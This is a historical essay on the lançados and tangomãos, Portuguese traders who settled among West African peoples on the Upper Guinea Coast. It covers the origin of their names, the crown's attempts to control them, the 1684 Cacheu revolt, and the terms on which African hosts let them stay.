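# The lançados and tangomãos: Portuguese traders who joined West African societies

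## Who the lançados and tangomãos were

The lançados were private traders, most of them Portuguese or Cape Verdean, who settled on the West African mainland between Senegal and Sierra Leone from the late fifteenth century. At first this broke royal law. They lived in African towns under African rulers, and many married there. Portuguese writers also called some of them tangomãos. Their history bears on the question of whether Europeans who lived in Africa without the backing of their own state remained a separate people, became African, or became something else.

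### The coast and the islands

The Upper Guinea Coast is low country cut by rivers and creeks. In *A History of the Upper Guinea Coast 1545-1800*, Rodney (1966) counted more than two dozen rivers that reach the sea independently between the Gambia and Cape Mount, in what is now Liberia. (Rodney starts the coast at the Gambia; other historians include Senegambia, the land between the Gambia and Senegal rivers.) Away from the banks, the ground seldom rises above thirty or forty metres. Tides of three to four metres, and of nearly seven in the Geba channel, push salt water far inland through the mangrove. Large ships were of little use on such a coast. As late as 1641, the master of a 400-ton vessel refused to take it into Cacheu, then the busiest port in the region. The trade therefore needed people to go up the creeks in small boats, collect goods and bring them down to the few good anchorages,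 and the lançados did this work.

Many peoples shared these rivers, most of them in small kingdoms or in villages with no king. The Mandinga held much of the Gambia. The Diola, Banhun, Casanga, Balanta and Papel lived between the Gambia and the Geba, the Bijago on the islands off the Geba's mouth, and the Biafada around the Rio Grande de Buba. The Sapi, ancestors of today's Temne and Bullom, lived south of Cape Verga in the country the Portuguese called Serra Leoa. The Diola, Balanta and Bijago were slow to admit Europeans, but Rodney found that every other people had at least some lançados among them. *Local African Responses to the Early Slave Trade in Upper Guinea* (Mark 2022) shows that African sailors were already carrying kola nuts north in small craft to exchange for cloth and cotton when the Portuguese arrived. The newcomers therefore joined an existing trade and had to learn its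 rules.

Portuguese ships passed the Cape Verde headland in 1444 and sighted the hills of Sierra Leone two years later. At first the Portuguese raided the coast for captives, but by 1456 they had turned to regular trade. The Cape Verde islands, about 300 miles from Senegal (Shabaka, 2013, *Transformation of "Old" Slavery into Atlantic Slavery*), became the base for this trade. They were uninhabited when the Portuguese began to colonise them in 1460. Santiago grew quickly, and in 1466 its settlers received a royal charter to trade on the mainland opposite. They exchanged cloth, horses and other island goods there for slaves, whom they put to work or sold on.

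The islands were dry and offered a poor man little, and the mainland was a short voyage away. Around 1507 many Christian Portuguese were already living as merchants in the household of the Casamansa, the Casanga king, according to a manuscript that Lang (2016) quotes in *Tangomão*. In 1508 the crown ordered the seizure of lançado property in Sierra Leone. Islanders still wanted to move to the mainland in 1581, when André Álvares de Almada, a trader from Santiago, travelled to Portugal and Spain to ask permission for them to settle in Sierra Leone. The crown refused because it feared that they would abandon the island altogether. By then the laws against the lançados were no longer enforced. Around 1590 the traders at Cacheu moved out of a Papel town into a stockade of their own.

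### Two names

*Lançado*, "thrown", is the past participle of the Portuguese verb *lançar*, and accounts differ on whether these men were thrown out or threw themselves. Popular accounts often take the word to mean men whom Portugal had expelled. That fits the convicts among them, but the early laws suggest that men left by choice. King Manuel I's code of 1514 threatened death to anyone who should "throw himself with the Negroes", in Rodney's translation. P. E. H. Hair, who translated Almada's *Brief Treatise on the Rivers of Guinea* (1984), a work of about 1594, allows for both senses. He gives the literal meaning as "those thrown away", with some suggestion of people throwing themselves away. The word began as an insult, close to "runaway", with a hint of "gone native". By Almada's day it had softened enough that Hair suggests "adventurer", which can express admiration or condemnation.

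*Tangomão* is harder to define. In January 1520 King Manuel, worried about lost revenue, complained to his agent on Santiago that many white men who crossed from the island to trade were staying behind to become tangomãos. A century later André Donelha, a Cape Verdean who had met such men on several rivers, defined the word just as broadly, as Portuguese who had thrown themselves into Guinea. The Jesuit Fernão Guerreiro, who edited his order's mission letters in Portugal, used it more narrowly, for a white trader who had gone to the extreme of adopting local religion and customs and had covered his body with tattoos. Donelha is probably the better guide to what the word ordinarily meant, because he had dealt with the men themselves. Guerreiro, as a missionary editor, had every reason to notice apostates.

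According to Rodney, some writers used *tangomão* only for the African-born helpers of white traders. The passage from Almada that Lang quotes uses *tangomás* only for women among the Biafada who spoke Portuguese and served the lançados. Lang reads this as the feminine of *tangomão* and as a name for the traders' companions, since the African men who worked for the traders had their own name, *grumetes*, which originally meant ships' boys. Rodney thought that common speech on the coast probably made a slight distinction between the two groups, with the tangomão closer to Africans by birth or by choice, while royal officials treated lançados and tangomãos as the same nuisance.

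Nobody has settled where the word *tangomão* came from. A 1988 historical dictionary of Cape Verde explained it as "tattooed men" without naming the language, and its 2007 successor gave an Arabic derivation instead. Rodney pointed to a class of priests in Sierra Leone called *tangomas*. They appear in the manuscript that Valentim Fernandes compiled in Lisbon between 1507 and 1510, which describes a great idol in the forest and the hereditary family that served it. Pilgrims brought the priest a few grains of gold and a goat or a hen, most of which he later ate at home. He went in alone to tell the idol who had sent the offering and what they wanted.

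Most scholars have treated the likeness between the priests' and traders' names as an accident. Lang thinks that both groups were go-betweens and that both names come from the Arabic *tarjumān*, "interpreter", which also gave English "dragoman". Rulers in the interior kingdoms spoke to petitioners through intermediaries. Mansa Musa of Mali spoke excellent Arabic but still used an interpreter to address an Egyptian emir in 1324. When the traveller Ibn Battuta visited Mali in 1352 and 1353, anyone who wished to address the king had to speak to an official named Dūghā, who grew rich on the gifts he received in this role. Arabic speakers called such a man *tarjumān*. Lang thinks that African languages borrowed the word, that it spread as far as Sierra Leone, and that African rulers applied it to the Portuguese who handled their dealings with the ships.

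Lang's derivation of *tangomão* from the Arabic for "interpreter" is attractive, but it requires the Arabic *r* to become an *n*, which he admits is a problem. He also cites no coastal court where the office had such a name, and Portuguese writers used other words for interpreters. If Lang is right, *lançado* refers to the man's departure from a Portuguese ship, while *tangomão* refers to the post he filled at the court that took him in, a role Africans already understood.

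### Who went, and how many

Most lançados were poor. Santiago had a gentry that included squires, knights and even nobles, according to a petition of 1512, but the lançados came mainly from the islanders below them. Almada later called Sierra Leone "the refuge and shelter of many", a place where a man of no standing could rise. Some lançados had failed to rejoin their ships. Because recruits came from licensed vessels as well as from smugglers, the crown began demanding deposits from departing crews.

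The number of criminals among them is less certain. The English captain George Fenner reported in 1566 that most people on the Cape Verde islands were serving sentences of exile. In 1591 another Englishman, Richard Rainolds, wrote that most of the lançados on the Gambia and elsewhere were banished men or fugitives guilty of "most heinous crimes". Both men were commercial rivals of the Portuguese. Rodney dismissed Rainolds's description as a gross overstatement and pointed to recorded offences such as marking playing cards. His correction is fair but limited, because the records he used come from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries and cannot show what sort of men Rainolds had met by 1591. One of those records, from 1644, also includes murder.

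A significant share of the lançados and tangomãos were New Christians, meaning Jews whom Portugal had converted, usually by force, and their descendants. In 1544 the captain of Santiago wrote of a multitude of them on the islands, and more seem to have come by way of Flanders after 1600. Some Senegambian ports later had synagogues. One New Christian, João Ferreira from the Portuguese town of Crato, became well known on the coast as Ganagoga, which Almada says means "a man who speaks all languages" in Biafada.

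A few lançados were not Portuguese. The Jesuit Baltasar Barreira found a Greek and an Indian in Sierra Leone in the first years of the seventeenth century. A Spaniard from Cuba had great influence at Hereges, south of the Gambia, in 1686, and in the 1750s the leading lançado on the Geba was Genoese. Rodney therefore preferred to use the term for any private European trader living among Africans, whatever his nationality. Most of the community around these traders were African grumetes. Some were slaves, some worked for what amounted to a wage, and some were in effect the trader's in-laws.

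No one ever counted the lançados as a body, and only a few figures for particular places survive. In 1582 Francisco de Andrade, sergeant-major of Santiago, gave the population of Santiago and Fogo as 1,608 whites, 400 freed slaves and 13,700 slaves, making slaves 87 per cent of the total. He also reported more than 100 whites at Guinala, a Biafada port on the Rio Grande de Buba, at the same date. That is a large number for one river port, equal to about one for every sixteen whites on the two main islands. Rodney gives Cacheu 1,500 people at the beginning of the seventeenth century, about 500 of them white, but he cites no document for the figure, so it deserves less trust than Andrade's.

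"White" is a doubtful category. Andrade's three classes leave out the freeborn islanders of mixed descent. Almada's maternal grandmother seems to have been black, but his family owned slaves and his father held a command on Santiago. He presumably counted as white, or at least as Portuguese, and some of the 500 at Cacheu may have too. The figures are better evidence of how many people were regarded as Portuguese than of how many had come from Europe.

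### The witnesses

Nearly everything written about the lançados and tangomãos in their own time comes from five men, none of whom was a lançado in the full sense. Fernandes, German by birth, never went to Africa and relied on what sailors told him, but his account is valuable because it is early. Almada traded on the rivers from the 1560s to the 1580s and wrote from what he had seen himself or heard from other traders. Hair considers him almost certainly the most important single source on the region before 1800. But Almada was urging the crown to found new bases on the mainland, and he took care to sound loyal. He denounces the French and English as enemies and does not mention that the islanders had good reasons to trade quietly with them.

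Donelha made at least three voyages between 1574 and 1585 but did not write until 1625, so his memories were at least forty years old. He got much of his information from tangomãos and also competed with them. On the Gambia he once met an African he had known as a slave on Santiago. With this man as interpreter, he bought goods at the price Africans charged one another, which he noted was very different from what they charged the tangomãos. Francisco de Lemos Coelho, another Cape Verdean and a slave trader, wrote in 1669 and revised his account in 1684. He gives advice to men who hoped to make a fortune on the coast, so he is frank about how to behave there and less concerned with whether they should go.

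Manuel Álvares, a Jesuit, had the opposite concern. He reached Sierra Leone in 1607, was mostly alone there after 1608, and died there in 1616 or 1617. His *Ethiopia Minor and a Geographical Account of the Province of Sierra Leone* (1990), a manuscript of about 1615 that Hair translated, contains close observation of Temne life among long denunciations of the Devil and superstition. It is more useful than the mission's official reports. Teixeira da Mota and Hair (1989) explain in *Jesuit Documents on the Guinea of Cape Verde* that those reports had to edify readers at home and are often vague about African matters. Priests regarded Portuguese who took part in African rites as lost souls, and their writings portray these men that way.

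Agreement between these texts can be misleading because some of them share a source. Barreira's mission obtained a copy of Almada's manuscript, and Guerreiro printed a summary of it in 1605 without naming Almada. French, Dutch and English compilers then repeated the material for two centuries. Álvares probably also drew on the manuscript for the northern rivers, where he had spent only weeks. Four books that describe the same custom may therefore all be based on one trader's visit in the 1570s.

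African testimony could correct some of this, but little of it reaches back far enough. Almada mentions Muslim holy men who wrote on paper and in bound books, though by his account nobody else could read them, and he complained that events worth recording were lost because nobody wrote them down. The coast from the Casamance to Guinea-Bissau had no professional oral historians like those of the Mandinga. The historian Mark found that detailed Diola memories begin in the early nineteenth century, while shrine histories go back into the eighteenth. Portugal's archives may still help, since Mark and the historian Horta regard them as a rich source of documents that scholars do not yet know.

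The written record favours traders who kept up their Portuguese connections, and it would do so even if every document had survived. A lançado entered the record when he sold to a Portuguese ship, quarrelled over a debt, asked for a priest or annoyed an official. Europeans had no reason to write about one who stopped doing these things and whose children grew up as Papel or Temne. The missionary André de Faro, in Sierra Leone in 1663 and 1664, wrote of a Portuguese man who had lived for more than twenty years in a remote and hidden spot so that no one would know of him. We know about him only because he failed to stay hidden. The surviving evidence therefore makes absorption into African societies look rarer and less complete than it was, though we cannot calculate by how much.

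### Four questions about absorption

Absorption, meaning the loss of a separate identity, involves four questions, and the answers could differ for the same person. Guerreiro's tattooed convert suggests a simpler process, in which a man gradually became less Portuguese and more African until he had crossed over, but the evidence does not fit that pattern neatly.

Whose law a lançado or tangomão obeyed depended on who could fine him, who judged his quarrels and who took his goods when he died. This is the best documented of the four questions, because traders complained about all three matters.

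Many emigrants married local women, according to *The Evolution of 'Portuguese' Identity* (Mark 1999). A wife from a local family gave a trader relatives on the coast, but the position of their children decided whether his descendants stayed there as strangers or as members of the community.

A writer's label and a trader's skin colour are both poor evidence of what the trader called himself. By the early sixteenth century, some people of mixed descent already went by the name "Portuguese".

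A lançado or tangomão might act for the crown, his own profit, his host or his children's standing in an African town. Motives were recorded less often than fines, so historians usually have to infer them from what people did when these interests conflicted, such as whether they went home when the king offered a pardon, or whom they sided with when their hosts and the Portuguese fought.

The merchants in the Casamansa's household around 1507 show why the four questions need separate answers. They lived under an African king's protection, but Fernandes calls them Christians and Portuguese, and they were there to trade. He says nothing in that passage about their wives and children, and he could only have known at second hand what they called themselves.

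## How traders left crown control and how the crown tried to recover it

The Portuguese crown treated trade with West Africa as its own property and charged others for a share in it. The charter of 1466 gave the settlers of Santiago their own judges and revenue office, and an exclusive licence to trade on the mainland between the Senegal river and Cape Mount. In the first half of the sixteenth century the crown sometimes ran the trade through its own agents and sometimes leased it to merchants. The lease for Cape Verde and Guinea was worth 8,000 gold cruzados a year in 1535. Later leases required the holder to send at least twelve ships in three years, all by way of Santiago, where royal officials collected duty.

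Private traders living on the rivers upset this arrangement. They seldom had much capital, so they took goods on credit from visiting ships and exchanged them with Africans for slaves and other cargo. They did better the more ships they dealt with, and had no reason to care whether a ship had a Portuguese licence. Rodney considers this the main reason for the laws against the lançados. The measures he describes mostly concern licences, cargoes, crews and confiscated goods, which supports his view.

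### Threats and a pardon, 1508–1520

King Manuel I promised the proceeds of the 1508 seizures in Sierra Leone to All Saints' Hospital in Lisbon, but he had no official on the mainland who could seize anything.

The code of 1514 regulated how men reached the coast. Anyone who went to Guinea without a royal licence faced death, and only licensed traders could send goods there. A ship bound for one port could stop at another only in an emergency. A captain who failed to bring his crew back on board risked a heavy fine and exile to Ceuta, the Portuguese town on the Moroccan coast. The death penalty for joining the Africans applied to people of every rank, both those who went and those who stayed.

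On 16 December 1517, Manuel closed the ports of Sierra Leone to the islanders, allowed them to sell only goods produced on the islands, and let them buy no more slaves than their farms needed. On 18 January 1518, he banned their mainland trade altogether, on pain of prison and the loss of ship and cargo. He gave only the vague official reason that the islanders had done "harm" to the trades of Guinea. Rodney argues that the real purpose was to stop the voyages that carried lançados to the mainland. He is probably right, though the ban would also have protected whoever was running the crown's trade at the time from competition.

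Two months later, on 15 March 1518, Manuel commissioned Bernardim Gomes to sail to Guinea and remove the lançados. Gomes was first to offer a pardon to any man who returned to Europe, though the man would forfeit half his goods and pay ten cruzados to All Saints' Hospital. If a man refused to embark, Gomes was to have the local king execute him. To secure the kings' help, he could offer them the lançados' goods and whatever gifts proved necessary.

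The plan depended on African rulers because Manuel had no force of his own on the coast. Rodney thinks it failed because these rulers regarded the traders as guests, whom a host must not harm. His direct evidence for that rule in Sierra Leone comes from the early seventeenth century, but nothing suggests that it was new then. The offer was also a poor bargain for the rulers, because a living trader kept bringing goods to his host, and rulers commonly took a stranger's property when he died anyway. Rodney does not say how many men accepted the pardon. He infers the plan's failure from the instructions that Afonso Lopes de Ávila received in January 1520, when he became factor, or royal commercial agent, at Santiago.

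Those instructions set rules for voyages that the king had outlawed two years before. Lopes de Ávila was to keep men from Portugal off the islanders' ships. Everyone who sailed for the coast was to leave a deposit: 200 cruzados for a captain, 150 for a pilot and 100 for an ordinary seaman. An ordinary seaman would probably have struggled to raise 100 cruzados, ten times the payment to the hospital required under the pardon of 1518. Having failed to put deserters to death, the crown was now trying to deter desertion with financial penalties.

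### From outlaws to subjects

Officials gradually accepted that the islands' trade needed people living on the mainland. In 1535 an official document mentioned the "factory of São Domingos" on the Cacheu river as if it were a royal trading post, although no royal factor served there. Another referred to Guinala in the same way in 1558. Rodney found no legislation hostile to the lançados from the second half of the sixteenth century.

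The Church helped to bring about this change. The diocese of Santiago occasionally sent a priest to look after the Portuguese on the mainland, though the Jesuits complained that these priests spent their time trading. Three Carmelite missionaries went to the Geba around 1584, and Cacheu got its own priest in 1598. The king, who by then ruled both Spain and Portugal, also called for a Jesuit mission to convert Africans and to serve "the Portuguese, his subjects, who dwell in those parts", though the code of 1514 had made it a capital crime for them to live there.

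In November 1605 the crown offered Cacheu a municipal charter, but it is uncertain whether the town accepted it. Rodney, who cites a copy of the charter, says that for some reason Cacheu did not. Havik (2002), in *A dinâmica das relações de gênero e parentesco num contexto comercial*, states that the town received its rights that year, but does not discuss the discrepancy. Either way, the offer shows that the crown now approved of a settlement it had not founded.

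A year later the king granted Sierra Leone to Pedro Álvares Pereira, a councillor of state, who promised to settle artisans there and build two forts over fourteen years. Almada had asked for much the same a generation earlier, without success. The French captured the first ship with its men, building materials and munitions, and the colony was never founded.

The crown had more success populating existing settlements, because it could sentence people to live in them. During the seventeenth century it regularly sent convicts to the mainland to add to the number of whites there. Around 1659 a captain of Cacheu suggested sending exiled couples as well.

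### The captains of Cacheu

Before 1614 the factors on the mainland worked for the merchants who held the lease. In December 1614 the governor of Cape Verde appointed João Tavares de Sousa as captain of infantry, factor and receiver of the royal revenues at Cacheu and the other rivers. The appointment did little to improve revenues. In 1616 the governor complained that more than 2,000 slaves had left Cacheu for Spanish America and that only half appeared in the town's books. In 1634 the crown received a report about Álvares Gonçalves, a prominent lançado imprisoned at Cacheu for procuring slaves for export at the treasury's expense. He had escaped and was working as a middleman again at Joala, in Senegambia.

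The captains' task became harder after December 1640, when Portugal broke away from the Spanish monarchy. The new king, João IV, banned trade at Cacheu with Spanish ships unless their owners had left a security deposit in Portugal. Spanish America was a profitable market for slaves from the coast, and Portugal had neither the ships nor the range of goods to replace Spain.

The residents of Cacheu soon found a way to make the captain, Luís de Magalhães, let ships trade. Their stockade had no water supply. Whenever a ship came into sight, the Papel camped around the stream and the spring outside, which guaranteed that he would give permission. João Pereira Corte-Real, a former governor of Cape Verde, reported that the Portuguese residents had incited the Papel to do this.

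Gonçalo de Gamboa de Ayala, who took over late in 1644, was the most determined of the captains. He paid the two neighbouring Papel rulers generously and kept Spanish ships out of Cacheu. He also tried to gather the traders where he could watch them. Those at Geba were notorious for dealing with foreigners, so he pressed them to move to Farim, on the upper Cacheu, which ships could reach only by passing his port. In return for a yearly tax of eight or nine slaves, they would have the trade of the upper river to themselves. This had some success, but the Spanish ships went to other rivers, especially the Gambia. Ayala eventually had eight of Cacheu's leading merchants imprisoned on Santiago and seized their goods.

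Most of his successors lacked either his honesty or his energy. António Fonseca Dornelas, for example, was accused of recording only 170 of the 700 slaves aboard a Spanish ship that left Cacheu in June 1662, and only four of the 1,200 iron bars it had brought in. Captains could make far more by joining the illegal trade than by suppressing it, and their superiors were a sea voyage away.

### The revolt of 1684

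In 1676 the crown tried a different method and created the Company of Cacheu, which had private investors. According to Havik, the company forbade residents of the islands and the mainland to trade with foreigners. Enforcement seems to have depended on who was captain. José Gonçalves de Oliveira, who arrived around June 1682, at first let the English and French trade as usual. Then he turned foreign ships away, even when they offered to pay duty, and restricted the movements of the leading traders. They petitioned the governor of Cape Verde in January 1684, without success.

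Bibiana Vaz, an elderly widow from one of the region's great Luso-African trading families, led the opposition. Historians use "Luso-African" for people of mixed Portuguese, Cape Verdean and African descent or culture. Vaz held no office and could not write Portuguese, but she owned a two-masted ship and had trading houses at Cacheu, at Farim and at Quimquim among the Banhun. She had also kept the fortune of her husband, Ambrósio Gomes, a former captain of Cacheu who died in 1679, although his son repeatedly asked the king for a share.

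Several traders met at Bibiana Vaz's house with the factor, the town's second-ranking official, and agreed to have the captain, Oliveira, killed. Someone warned him, and he survived the attempt in February. Early in March a Spanish Capuchin friar, who reportedly had a grudge against Oliveira, advised the traders to imprison him instead and drew up a list of charges. A copy of the traders' signed complaint is dated 20 March, which fits Havik's date of 25 March 1684 for the seizure. Vaz, her brother Ambrósio and her kinsman Francisco ambushed Oliveira as he came out of mass. They chained him like a slave, and Vaz publicly declared him guilty of abusing his power. They then sent him upriver to Farim, where she kept him in a dark, narrow corridor of her house. According to Rodney, he escaped after fourteen months.

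Ambrósio Vaz, Santos de Vidigal Castanho and Manuel de Andrade took over the government of Cacheu. The rebels issued three decrees. The first barred any captain from Portugal or Cape Verde until the rebels had reported to the king and received his decision. The second rejected the company and barred its agents from the town, even as private persons. The third banned the Portuguese from trading with Africans except through the residents of Cacheu, on pain of losing their goods.

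Rodney and Havik both refer to a "Republic of Cacheu", a phrase Havik takes from the official inquiry that followed. In the Portuguese of the time, *república* could mean any political community, including one under a king, and the rebels reaffirmed their loyalty to the crown. Rodney places the affair in a long struggle for free trade. That is true of trade with foreign ships, but the decree on trade with Africans gave the residents a monopoly.

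The inquiry maintained that ordinary people had not really supported the revolt and had acted out of fear and ignorance. The historian João Barreto later dismissed the revolt as the work of a few seditious individuals. Rodney's account is more convincing, because the denunciation of Oliveira circulated widely and everyone who received it signed. Andrade represented the traders of Farim, and another delegate had come from a tributary of the Casamance. Some people may have signed under pressure, but the royal commissioner conceded that he could punish only about a dozen traders because so many had been involved.

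António de Barros Bezerra, the only man the rebels had been willing to accept as captain, arrived in May 1685 with two ships from Portugal, and a smaller vessel and a hundred men from Cape Verde. He met no resistance. He promised lighter punishment to those who co-operated, and sent Ambrósio Vaz, Andrade and the factor to Santiago. He would have treated Bibiana Vaz leniently, but the Overseas Council, the king's colonial advisers in Lisbon, insisted on her arrest.

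She had taken refuge in the house of a Banhun ruler. The official who got her out in 1687 spent heavily on presents for her hosts and relatives, and later wrote that he was lucky not to have been poisoned. He also reported that two ships from the Gambia had waited for him off Cacheu, hoping to free her. He found almost nothing to confiscate because all her property was in African territory. Her slaves fled there too when officials tried to take them.

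Bibiana Vaz spent about a year on Santiago, where rich merchants stood surety for her. By June 1688 she was home at Quimquim, and Bezerra wrote that the African kings were now satisfied. In return for her own pardon and her brother's release, she agreed to pay for a stone fort at Bolor, at the mouth of the Cacheu. According to Havik, the first half was due when Francisco, who had charge of her goods, came back to Cacheu, but the agreement set no date for his return. In 1691 the commissioner advised against pressing the family harder. He warned that they would disappear among the Africans, nobody would find their goods, and the crown would lose everything. Ambrósio eventually went free and spent the next thirty years signing petitions against royal policy.

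Castanho seems never to have been arrested. He was offered a pardon in exchange for paying a fine and maintaining two of Cacheu's bastions, and very soon afterwards he became the crown's captain there.

### Whose choice was the break?

Most of the early lançados chose to stay on the coast. They could have gone home on their ships, and the pardon of 1518 gave them another, expensive chance to leave. Staying made them outlaws only because the king claimed the trade they lived by. In 1518 he put even law-abiding islanders in the same position by banning a trade that an earlier charter had allowed them.

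New Christians had less freedom to choose. Green's *Masters of Difference* describes Cape Verde as a place where they could escape the Inquisition, because Portugal did not effectively control it. Fear of the Inquisition explains later arrivals better than the first ones, since Portugal had no Inquisition until 1536. The men whom Manuel threatened in 1508 and 1518 were therefore not fleeing it, although the forced conversions of the 1490s may have driven some of them abroad.

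Few of the traders we know about wanted to be rid of the king. In 1641 the residents of Bissau, Guinala, Geba and Cacheu congratulated João IV on his accession, almost a year late. They explained that no Portuguese ship had called in that time and that it would have been improper to send the message on a Spanish one. They also asked whether they were to starve for their loyalty, because locusts had caused two years of famine.

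In 1647 Ayala told Lisbon that the king did not have three loyal subjects in Cacheu. The merchants demanded Ayala's recall that same year. They denied that they were traitors, claimed credit for preserving the town, and complained that he had charged one trader taxes worth eighty slaves on a single journey. Ayala took loyalty to mean obeying the king's rules on trade, which the merchants had broken for years and went on breaking, while the merchants took it to mean recognising the king as their ruler, as even the rebels of 1684 did.

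These letters come from the larger ports, where traders had the most to gain from royal favour. A trader on a remote creek in Sierra Leone may never have thought about the king. But even the merchants of Cacheu could choose which royal orders to obey, because an African ruler willing to take them in controlled the land just outside the stockade.

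## The terms on which African rulers let them stay

A trader who wanted to live on the rivers had to find a host, a king, chief or noble who would answer for his life and goods. Coastal towns had long received African merchants in this way. According to Mark, the Portuguese also had to follow local practice, which restricted their travel and barred them from owning land. A lançado therefore lived under his host's law, whatever he called himself and whoever his relatives were.

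### What the host provided

Almada describes how the arrangement worked among the Biafada of Guinala until the early 1580s. The Biafada lived in large, separate households, called *apolonias*, rather than in villages. Each belonged to a noble, who lived there with his wives, sons and other relations. A trader lodged in one of these households, often more than a league from the next trader, and the noble's brothers, sons and other relatives shared the duty of protecting the trader.

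The host could also help a trader keep his slaves. If one ran away, the trader took the local lord a flagon of wine or some other present, and the lord beat out the news on a *bambalo*, a hollowed log audible two or three leagues away. This alerted the whole district, and Almada says that escape was impossible. Rodney found that by the eighteenth century English traders also expected a host to ensure that local goods were available and to take responsibility for their debts.

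A host could not easily drop these duties when they became inconvenient. Early in the seventeenth century a Portuguese trader urged the king of Sierra Leone to act against two African visitors from Cape Mount. The king answered that they were his guests and he could not harm them. People there used the same word for friendly African visitors as for the Portuguese, so Rodney argues that Africans had extended to Europeans the rules they already applied among themselves. The Biafada even considered a bird that settled in a tree beside a house to be the householder's guest, and nobody could kill it without his permission.

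But the protection came from particular people, and it could end when a king died. At Biguba, another Biafada kingdom, the Portuguese moved their goods on to their ships as soon as the king fell ill. When he died, the nobles eligible to succeed him and their followers broke into the traders' houses and robbed them. The disorder often lasted a year or more, until there was a new king. Almada compared it to Rome after the death of a pope.

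### Gifts, rent and tax

In return the stranger gave presents, many of them obligatory. Visitors to the bay of Sierra Leone gave the Bullom chief a present before they took on water. Traders gave presents to Banhun chiefs for permission to collect wax, and later to the king at Cacheu for letting their fort stand. Rodney calls these the equivalents of a purchase price, a tax and a rent. He still thinks the word "gift" matters, because hosts gave presents as well as received them. European traders carefully recorded the presents they gave as a cost, but less often admitted what they received. One English agent, whose superiors in London had told him to refuse presents, protested in 1703 that Africans gave them to every white newcomer.

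Manuel Álvares complained that an African who gave a chicken expected a goat, and one who gave a goat expected a cow. By the middle of the eighteenth century Europeans called this exchange "service", and a trader who failed to return a present could expect a "palaver", or formal dispute.

Rodney believes that such exchanges did not begin as a way to make a profit. His best evidence comes from Richard Jobson, an Englishman who travelled up the Gambia in 1621. Near the mouth, where the Portuguese traded, people firmly demanded a payment. Further up, the payments became smaller, and people accepted them as a courtesy. Rodney takes the upper river as a guide to how people on the coast had behaved when Europeans were new to them. He may be right, but rulers near the mouth also had more ships to tax and could stop a trader from reaching anyone beyond them, so they might have charged more than their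 neighbours upstream even if both had met the Portuguese in the same year.

People also asked the traders for small things, such as an old hat, a meal or a torn shirt. The Portuguese regarded this as begging. Among the Biafada they learned to reply *maloco*, "toad", which was such a bad omen that the person asking left at once. Rodney suggests that many Africans saw these requests as part of ordinary hospitality, which obliged a rich man to share.

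### Oaths, courts and chai

No court had authority over both the trader and the king, so their agreements depended on oaths. On the Cacheu river, when Banhun and Papel rulers swore to uphold the law, they ate the flesh of a dog and offered its blood to their *china*, or idol. They then threw two or more cockerels, tied by the legs to a stone, into the river. Almada says that Portuguese who lived in African towns there often did not feel safe until the king had sworn, which he did every year.

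The Bijago had a ceremony to protect visiting ships. A noble came out in his canoe, and the crew told him the vessel was his and put the end of a rope in his hand. He killed a goat or a chicken, smeared a little of its blood on the feet of the ship's master and hung the carcass across his chest. After that, the ship was safe from everyone except the people of other islands. The traders depended on this ceremony, which priests would have called idolatry, because a Christian oath would not have bound their hosts.

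In the trade language of the coast, an offence against local law was called a *chai*, and the offender had to answer for it in court. Among the Casanga, the king or a lord sat with several elders. Both parties spoke, witnesses gave their evidence aloud, and the judges decided on the spot. If the proof was too weak, the parties drank "red water", a potion made from bark. The first to vomit went free, and many of the others died. Almada alleges, without saying how he learned it, that when the king wanted a rich man's property, the official who served the drink hid poison on his thumb and dipped his thumb in the cup.

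Some of these laws were familiar to the Portuguese. Felling another man's trees was an offence in much of Europe too, though on this coast the trees might also be sacred. Others were strange to them. The Biafada forbade anyone to kill a certain turkey-like bird because they believed these birds were the souls of their ancestors. Experienced traders knew how serious this was, and sometimes shot and ate the birds in secret. A lançado could also bring a charge against an African and, as Rodney notes, have it decided in open court.

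Traders could profit from the harshest of these laws. In 1570 Almada was staying at the residence of the Casanga king, who owed him money and was putting off payment. A man fell from a palm tree and died. Casanga law treated anyone who died this way as a witch, so the king's officers seized nearly forty of the dead man's relatives, and the king used them to pay his debt to Almada. Almada pitied the dead man and thought that kings kept such laws for the revenue, but he does not say that he objected to the payment.

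### Wrecks and dead men's goods

Traders most resented the rules about their own property. If a ship ran aground, it belonged to the ruler of that shore. According to a report of 1558, rulers thought that a hulk on the beach added to their prestige, and they would not help to refloat one. They usually held the crew for ransom. Near the mouth of the Cacheu, the Diola watched for ships that missed the channel. If one touched bottom, they attacked it, and at night they cut its ropes so that it drifted ashore.

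Rodney compares the rule on wrecks with a hunting law that let a ruler claim an animal that died on his land, even if another ruler's subjects had wounded it elsewhere. This explains why a ruler might see a stranded ship as his by right, but it does not justify cutting the ropes, which the traders had reason to call robbery.

A ruler also took the goods of any trader who died in his country, including goods he was holding for somebody else. Many lançados traded with goods bought on credit, so a merchant on Santiago could lose his cargo if his debtor on the mainland died. Lemos Coelho wrote that the practice began when a lançado made a king his heir and people afterwards treated his case as the rule. Rodney thinks it much more likely that rulers were applying existing African law. He points to a powerful Diola king of the early sixteenth century who inherited from everyone who died in his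 lands. This king was also the only ruler who could claim the goods of his own subjects when they died abroad. If only that power was unusual, other kings presumably also inherited from those who died in their lands.

Mark found that when a trader died along most of the coast from the Gambia to the Rio Grande, his goods went either to the ruler or to his local widow, and through her to her mother's side of the family. In both cases the wealth stayed in Africa. In *A complex historical interaction*, a review of George Brooks's *Eurafricans in Western Africa* (2003), Havik identifies this custom as a recurring reason traders found it hard to build up capital. He gives equal weight to restrictions on land. Ruling families let strangers use it only for trade and settlement, so the traders never became self-sufficient, and their hosts controlled the supply of water, food and fuel.

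Sick men went out to a ship if they could to avoid the rule, because the king had no claim on a man who died afloat. Almada knew of only two exceptions on the coast. One was the fortified settlement near Guinala, where he says the Biafada respected the guns. The other was the Cacheu river, which he called the São Domingos. He gives no reason for the second exception.

### Landlords or hosts?

Brooks called this arrangement "landlord and stranger". Havik traces the idea from the sociologist Georg Simmel to work on Sierra Leone that Vernon Dorjahn and Christopher Fyfe published in the early 1960s. Rodney knew that work and accepted its terms for the eighteenth century, when English traders used them too, but he preferred "host and guest" for the sixteenth. Portuguese writers called both the chief and the lançado *hóspede*, which can mean host or guest, and Rodney thought the early relationship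 was warmer than a tenancy. Among the Sapi, for example, a newly arrived trader received a hot bath and then a wife from the chief's household.

The two models include mostly the same obligations for each side. They differ on whether the payments grew out of hospitality or existed from the start, and there is too little evidence from the early years to decide. As Rodney admits, we know about the good period largely from Portuguese complaints at the end of the century that it was over. Traders who were paying more than before were likely to remember their old hosts as generous. "Landlord" is also slightly misleading for the Biafada households, where a trader's safety depended on a family as well as on permission to use a plot of land.

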